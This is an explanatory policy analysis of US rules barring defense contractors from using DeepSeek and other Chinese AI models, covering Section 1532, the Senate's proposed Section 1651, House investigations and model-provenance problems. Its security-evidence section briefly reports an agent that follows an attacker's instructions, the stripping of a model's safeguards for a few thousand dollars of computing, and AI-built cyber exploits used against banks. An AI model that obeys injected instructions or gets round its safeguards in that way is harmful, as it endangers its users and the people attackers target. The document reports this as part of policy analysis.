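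Freshfields expects the department to make companies throughout the supply chain certify compliance before they can win work. A false certificate could lead to a case under the False Claims Act, which penalizes companies that knowingly make false claims for government money. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a company could not avoid liability by deciding not to ask its suppliers. This risk seems mostly a future one, as no certificate for Section 1532 has turned up so far.

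The lawyers also predicted that the department would base its AI security rules on the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, its program for checking contractors' cybersecurity. They thought the department was unlikely to abandon the program. The department has kept it, but in July 2026 it suspended the planned move to the next phase and told contracting officers to remove or revise the existing requirements. For now, the officers may ask contractors only for self-assessments. An outside check on which AI models contractors use therefore looks further off than when the act passed.

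### One software supply chain

Suppose a shipyard repairing Navy vessels buys maintenance software from an American company. One feature summarizes repair logs with a renamed copy of DeepSeek's weights, running on an American server. Another translates manuals with Alibaba's Qwen. A third searches for spare parts with a model from a small Chinese start-up. The shipyard has also hired a subcontractor to inspect welds, and the subcontractor's engineers write their reports with the DeepSeek app.

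The shipyard has to stop using the log summaries for Navy work, even though it didn't know which model produced them. It may keep the translation feature unless the Secretary issues guidance against Qwen. It should also tell the subcontractor to stop using the app on this job, since relying on the literal reading of "contractor" would be risky.

The start-up is the difficult case. As a Chinese company, it falls under the optional ban, so the shipyard may use its model unless there is guidance against it. A link to High Flyer would put it under the automatic ban, and several kinds of link are possible:

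- The start-up trained its model on High Flyer's computers. "Funded by" appears separately in the definition, so "supported by" presumably covers help other than money. Free or discounted computing would probably count, and it resembles what High Flyer did for DeepSeek. Renting the machines at the market price looks more like an ordinary purchase.
- High Flyer helped the start-up years ago and has had nothing to do with it since. The text sets no time limit, so old support might still count, even if the start-up built its current model without any.
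- High Flyer owns 60 percent of an investment fund, and the fund bought 30 percent of the start-up from an earlier investor. Multiplying the two gives High Flyer an indirect stake of 18 percent, just under the threshold. If High Flyer's control of the fund means that the fund's whole holding counts, the stake is 30 percent. The text does not say which method to use.

The definition's wording is also ambiguous. It covers AI from an entity "supported by High Flyer or an entity with respect to which" High Flyer owns at least 20 percent. The more natural reading is that the company High Flyer partly owns must itself be the developer. But the words could also cover a developer that only receives support from such a company. Under that reading, the shipyard would also have to investigate the start-up's other backers.

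The shipyard probably can't do this from public records. Registration data may show a Chinese company's shareholders but won't show a gift of computing time. The shipyard would ask the software company for a written statement about the start-up, and the software company would have to get the facts from China. If the start-up doesn't answer, replacing its model may be cheaper than resolving the legal question. Replacing it isn't always easy either. The House Homeland Security Committee concluded that the United States lacks a competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers want.

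### The Section 1260H list and its own contracting ban

Any AI developer on the Section 1260H list of Chinese military companies is a covered artificial intelligence company, so the Secretary can issue guidance against its models if he finds that they pose a risk. Most Chinese developers are already covered because they are domiciled in China, but a listing can matter for Alibaba, whose domicile is debatable.

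In June 2026 the list grew to 188 firms, including Alibaba and Baidu, according to Tech Times' *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30* (2026). The Defense Department's July memo confirms Alibaba's listing and cites the Federal Register notice of the decision, so Alibaba is a covered company.

Nine Republican lawmakers reportedly asked the department in December 2025 to add DeepSeek to its list, but it is unclear whether the department agreed. Tech Times did not mention DeepSeek among the companies it highlighted, but it highlighted only a handful of the 188 on the list. The ban in Section 1532 applies to DeepSeek whether or not it is listed.

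A listing also triggers Section 805 of the fiscal 2024 NDAA, which since 30 June 2026 has barred the department from entering into, renewing or extending contracts with listed companies. This bar does not restrict which models contractors run. If the shipyard in the example downloaded Qwen for free, the department would not be contracting with Alibaba. Another part of Section 805, due to take effect in June 2027, concerns goods and services that reach the department through other companies, so it could matter more to sellers of software built on Qwen.

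The department has given contractors more help with Section 805 than with Section 1532. It launched a website that explains the Section 805 restrictions and how to seek a waiver, according to *Pentagon Launches Section 805 Website for Defense Industry Guidance* (Edwards, 2026).

Alibaba has gone to court, with only a narrow effect so far. Another law bars the department from contracting with companies whose lobbyists also represent a firm on the list. On 5 July a federal court in California ordered a temporary waiver of that rule for Alibaba while the court considers the company's request for an injunction. The department then told its contracting officers to keep treating Alibaba as a Chinese military company for all other purposes, so the order did not take Alibaba out of the optional ban.

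### The argument between Emil Michael and Dean Ball

In July 2026 the restrictions came up in a public quarrel over how far the government should discourage the use of Chinese models. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, who had helped design the administration's AI Action Plan while at the White House, predicted that the administration would end up creating regulatory risk around Chinese models. Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026) reports that Ball argued the Pentagon and other agencies had already sent regulated companies a message by blocking their own employees from using Chinese AI. Under Secretary of Defense Emil Michael replied that this had happened through a "democratic process" and was "not some Deep State scheme". In less well-sourced accounts, Michael added that the law restricts "only those models", and Ball answered that the department had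 blocked DeepSeek first.

Ball is right about the sequence, since the Pentagon moved to block DeepSeek's website almost 11 months before Congress passed the ban. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) also describes responses led by the executive branch in Texas, New York and Virginia by mid-February of that year. But the Pentagon blocked one website, not the model itself, so Ball's point is too broad if it means that the department had blocked Chinese AI in general.

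Michael is right that Congress passed the ban that now applies to the department and its contractors. "Only those models" fairly describes the automatic ban, provided the phrase includes models from other companies tied to High Flyer. But it omits the Secretary's power under Section 1532 to extend the restrictions to other Chinese developers without a new law. If Michael did use those words, they suggest that the department had issued no guidance extending them by July, since an official of his rank would presumably have known about it.

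David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House on AI, asked whether Ball was promoting regulatory capture, meaning rules that would benefit Ball's new employer, OpenAI. Ball responded that he was not proposing to discourage Chinese AI through poorly justified informal pressure. His prediction may be accurate whatever OpenAI stands to gain from it. A cautious contractor who relied on the law firms' broader summaries would already have given up Qwen without any order from the Pentagon.

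## Attempts to extend the ban to other Chinese models, April to December 2026

In 2026 Congress turned from DeepSeek to Chinese open-weight models in general, because American companies were building products on models from several Chinese developers. Two House committees investigated the practice. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved Section 1651 of its fiscal 2027 defense bill, which would add ten developers to the automatic ban and cover models derived from theirs.

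Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company was "relying a lot" on Alibaba's Qwen, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). By September 2026, most of the capable open-weight models were Chinese, including models from Zhipu, Moonshot AI and Alibaba as well as DeepSeek (Hedlin, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, 2026). Banning one developer therefore does little, since a company that gives up DeepSeek can download a comparable Chinese model the same day.

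### The joint House investigation

On 29 April 2026, John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China and Andrew Garbarino, the New York Republican who chairs the Homeland Security Committee, opened a joint investigation and wrote to Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The letters asked about the companies' use of Chinese models, why they chose them and their communications with the developers, according to *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026).

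The chairmen wrote to the food delivery company DoorDash on 31 July. In the letter, quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026), they acknowledged that Chinese open-weight models can offer competitive capabilities, lower costs and greater customization. Smalley's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026) reports that the three companies were using the models for customer assistance, coding projects and taking inventory.

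The committees published their report on 20 November. It has five findings:

- American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and much of this use is hard to track.
- Companies adopt them for their cost, flexibility and near-frontier performance, and the United States has no open-weight alternative that competes on both price and performance.
- Much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and American firms help supply the data that trains Chinese ones.
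- China gives models away as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent on them, and has begun to make money from that dependence.
- The risks are growing as the models improve, and their behavior and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss.

The third finding extends the distillation charge well beyond DeepSeek. In their April letter to Airbnb (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026), the chairmen accused Chinese laboratories of stealing from American models on a large scale and giving away the results as open weights. The November report adds that federal investigations found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the American models' outputs. If so, part of the Chinese models' price advantage comes from research that American companies paid for.

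In discussing dependence on Chinese models, the House Committee on Homeland Security cites new licenses that require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Neither would disable copies that companies had already downloaded. The more realistic risk is that a company builds its product around one family of models and then cannot get the next version on acceptable terms.

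The chairmen compare Chinese AI models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove it. The chairmen argue that AI models are harder to trace than equipment, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

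The chairmen are probably right about tracing, but their comparison with Huawei is weaker on the difficulty of removal. Replacing Huawei equipment meant sending crews to cell towers, while a company that reaches its model through a standard interface can sometimes switch by changing its software and retesting it. The chairmen write that replacing derivative models can take months, which is serious for a small company but much shorter than the years they describe for Huawei.

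### Bans or disclosure?

The committees mainly recommend disclosure and American alternatives. They group their recommendations under five aims: building an American alternative, knowing which models are running, sharing threat information, penalizing illicit extraction, and setting durable rules with allies. Smalley counts 12 recommendations, including an American open-weight initiative, a standard for model provenance, and systematic evaluation of Chinese models.

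One recommendation would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. This goes further than Section 1532, but it would not stop Airbnb from using Qwen to answer customers. None of the recommendations Smalley describes would ban private use in general.

### The newer security evidence

The 2025 tests of DeepSeek mostly concerned dangers to the user, such as an agent that follows an attacker's instructions. Much of the newer evidence concerns what an attacker could do with a Chinese model. The committees report that NIST identified a model from Zhipu as the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date. They also cite an American developer's finding in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits on its own, at a level comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. They say a user could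 remove the model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars of computing.

The committees conclude that Chinese models are no longer "safely six months behind the American frontier" in critical areas, particularly cybersecurity. The research group Epoch AI puts the gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). Hedlin reports that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months in July.

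These claims conflict less than they appear to. The committees' own example compares a Zhipu model from September with an American model deemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. That lag is within the British range and slightly below Epoch AI's estimate. The example does not show that Zhipu had caught up with the best American models of September. The committees have a stronger case if they mean that a six-month lead is no longer safe, because anyone can now download a model with abilities that an American company recently withheld.

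The committees cite public reports that an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October with a Chinese penetration-testing tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. No rule for Pentagon contractors would have stopped that attacker, so the breaches are a better argument for stronger defenses than for a procurement ban.

The fifth finding, that ordinary tests may miss differences in a model's behavior, is more relevant to a ban. If testing cannot show that a model is safe, the department has some reason to judge it by its developer instead. The same problem exists for any model whose developer does not disclose its training methods, so this reasoning also depends on distrust of the Chinese government. The committees drew on a joint advisory that the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued in September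 2026, which suggests the agencies share at least some of the concern.

### Section 1651 of the Senate bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee reported its fiscal 2027 NDAA on 15 June 2026. Section 1651 of the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) would amend Section 1532 rather than replace it.

The bill would extend the automatic ban to AI developed by Baidu, Zhipu AI, Moonshot AI, 01.AI, MiniMax, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei, ByteDance and Xiaomi. It adds these ten companies to DeepSeek and High Flyer, for a total of twelve. In October, the newsletter China Tech Bite mistakenly counted DeepSeek among the ten. The drafting looks hasty in places. One entry reads "the Chinese company Mistral-rival Minimax", apparently a description copied from elsewhere.

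The new entries are narrower than the one for High Flyer. They cover AI that the named company developed, not AI from firms it owns, funds or supports. A start-up that Alibaba finances would therefore stay under the optional ban unless the bill also named the start-up or its model was derived from a barred one.

Section 1651 would make the ban less optional by requiring the Secretary to "issue" guidance on covered companies. He now only has to "consider issuing" it. He would still determine which AI poses a risk to national security, so he could presumably comply by issuing narrow guidance. Contractors, who now get no grace period, would have 90 days after the guidance is issued to stop using the AI it covers.

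There is no matching grace period for the ten named developers, because Section 1532 counts its 30 days from December 2025 and Section 1651 does not change that date. Under a literal reading, a contractor would have to stop using Qwen on defense work the day the bill became law, but would get 90 days' notice for a model from an obscure Chinese start-up. Congress probably did not intend this, and negotiators could easily fix it.

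The largest change concerns derivative models. The bill defines one as a model with weights, parameters or training outputs "derived in whole or in material part" from another model. Its examples are fine-tuning (further training), quantization (storing the weights less precisely to save memory), distillation and merging. The definition has two effects:

- Any model derived from a named developer's AI would fall under the automatic ban, whoever made the new model.
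- Any company that produces or provides a model derived from a covered company's AI would itself become a covered artificial intelligence company.

The second effect could extend to many American firms. A cloud provider that offers a compressed copy of Qwen would seem to qualify, because quantization is on the list and the bill applies to companies that "provide" derivative models as well as those that make them. The Secretary could then issue guidance against the provider's other AI products, but only after finding that they posed a risk.

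### Where the proposals stand

The bill text lists no sponsor for Section 1651. Roger Wicker, a Mississippi Republican, reported the whole bill for the committee, but he may not have proposed this section.

The House Armed Services Committee approved its own bill on 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed a bill, but the Senate's bill had only cleared committee. It is unclear whether the House bill, H.R. 8800, contains anything like Section 1651. A later news search found no compromise text, so the provision's status in December 2026 is uncertain.

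If the House has no equivalent, Section 1651 would have to get through the negotiations as a Senate-only proposal, as the original DeepSeek ban probably did. It would also compete for attention with other AI measures. In June a coalition of more than 20 security experts and advocates asked congressional leaders to include five AI export-control provisions in the same act, according to FDD Action's *National Security Experts Urge Congress to Include AI Export Control Provisions* (2026).

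In October, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota, a New York Republican, introduced a separate bill, the China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670). It would reportedly apply to all federal agencies and cover software built on barred models, which makes it much broader than Gottheimer's 2025 bill on government devices. It could easily stall in committee, as the stand-alone bills of that year did.

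### Two derivative models

An American company could download Moonshot's weights, train them further on programming tasks and sell the result as a coding tool. Section 1532 currently allows a defense contractor to use such a tool, unless the Secretary has issued guidance covering it. Section 1651 would bar it, because fine-tuning is on the bill's list of methods and most of the model's abilities would still come from Moonshot's training.

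*Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026), from the House Select Committee on China, criticizes both companies for building products on Chinese models.

A contractor who had already used the tool to write software for the Navy would have to stop using the tool on that contract. The Navy could probably keep the software, because Section 1532 requires the removal of AI, and ordinary code is not AI. The tool's maker would also become a covered company. If it later built a model that was not derived from a Chinese one, that model would be lawful for defense work only as long as the Secretary issued no guidance against it.

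Suppose a second American company builds a model from scratch, using none of Alibaba's weights, and trains it only on answers from Qwen. The company has a strong argument under Section 1532 that it developed the model itself. It would almost certainly lose that argument under Section 1651, because the definition there names distillation and all of the training material came from a barred model.

The result is less clear if Qwen's answers made up 2 percent of the training data, or if the company collected them by accident from public web pages. "Material part" presumably excludes trivial amounts, but the bill sets no percentage and doesn't specify whether to measure the quantity of data or its effect. A small set of worked solutions could contribute more to a model's reasoning than a much larger set of casual conversations.

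The security case for barring the second model is also weaker. It might pick up political slant from Qwen's answers if they covered political subjects. But it would not contain Qwen's weights, and NIST measured the vulnerabilities in copies of DeepSeek's weights.

### How could a buyer prove it?

The coding tool's weights would be the best evidence of its origin. A fine-tuned model usually keeps the original's structure, and most of its weights stay close to their original values, so a specialist who has both models' files can often recognize the relationship. Heavy retraining or merging makes this harder. A contractor who uses the tool over the internet normally sees only its answers and cannot make the comparison.

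The model trained on Qwen's answers has none of Qwen's original weights to compare. It might call itself Qwen when asked, but it could have learned that from web pages. Proof would have to come from the developer's records of which data it used, where the data came from and which accounts generated it.

Section 1652 of the U.S. Senate bill would require much of this paperwork. The department could not sign, renew or extend a contract for goods or services that use AI until the contractor had submitted an "artificial intelligence functional bill of materials". The document would list each model's name, supplier, version, origin and lineage, and each dataset's origin, lineage and country of origin. The contractor would have to be able to deliver an updated version within 48 hours of a request.

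This would help an honest contractor whose suppliers keep good records, but it would not expose a supplier who lies about a model's lineage or never knew it. The document must include an "integrity reference" for each model, probably a digital fingerprint of the file. The department can use a fingerprint to confirm that it received the file the contractor described, but not to determine who trained the model or on what data.

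Critics can fairly object that such a rule burdens careful companies while dishonest ones evade it by renaming a model. The usual reply is that the False Claims Act should deter some sellers. That reply is stronger for fine-tuned models, whose weights an investigator could later examine, than for distilled ones. A rule limited to models that contain a barred developer's weights would be easier to enforce and would still cover the main technical concerns. It would do less to punish Chinese companies for distillation, but their distillation was not the problem with an American company's use of Qwen's answers.

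### Cost and research

The most practical objection is that contractors would have to use weaker models, and the committees concede much of this in their second finding. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculates that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models, while the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. A contractor restricted to American open-weight models would therefore give up about three months of progress.

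That loss is probably tolerable for summarizing repair logs or drafting reports, but it matters more for difficult programming. Contractors could also use closed American models, but they would have to pay for them and could not run or modify the weights themselves. Raschka's calculation is based on benchmark scores, so it does not measure how much more an American model would cost for the same work.

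Supporters of a ban answer that without one, companies will choose the cheaper model. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies told Smalley that they will "ignore security and safety issues" to lower their initial costs. The defense budget can absorb some extra expense, and a guaranteed market might encourage American developers to release better open models. But a ban does not produce those models by itself, and if Congress acts before they exist, the added cost will probably burden small contractors most.

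The objection about research is stronger than it was when the ban covered only DeepSeek. Researchers value open-weight models because they can inspect and change the weights, and a laboratory working under a defense contract could lose access to most of the capable ones at once. Section 1651 partly addresses this by keeping the existing research waivers.

University laboratories funded by grants may not need a waiver, because Section 1532 restricts contractors working under a contract. Section 1650 of the Senate bill, a separate rule on citing sources in AI outputs, expressly includes grants and cooperative agreements, but Section 1651 does not add them. Case-by-case waivers pose a difficulty for researchers who do work under contract. A study of model security might compare dozens of Chinese models and their derivatives, and the law does not make clear whether one waiver could cover the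 whole project.
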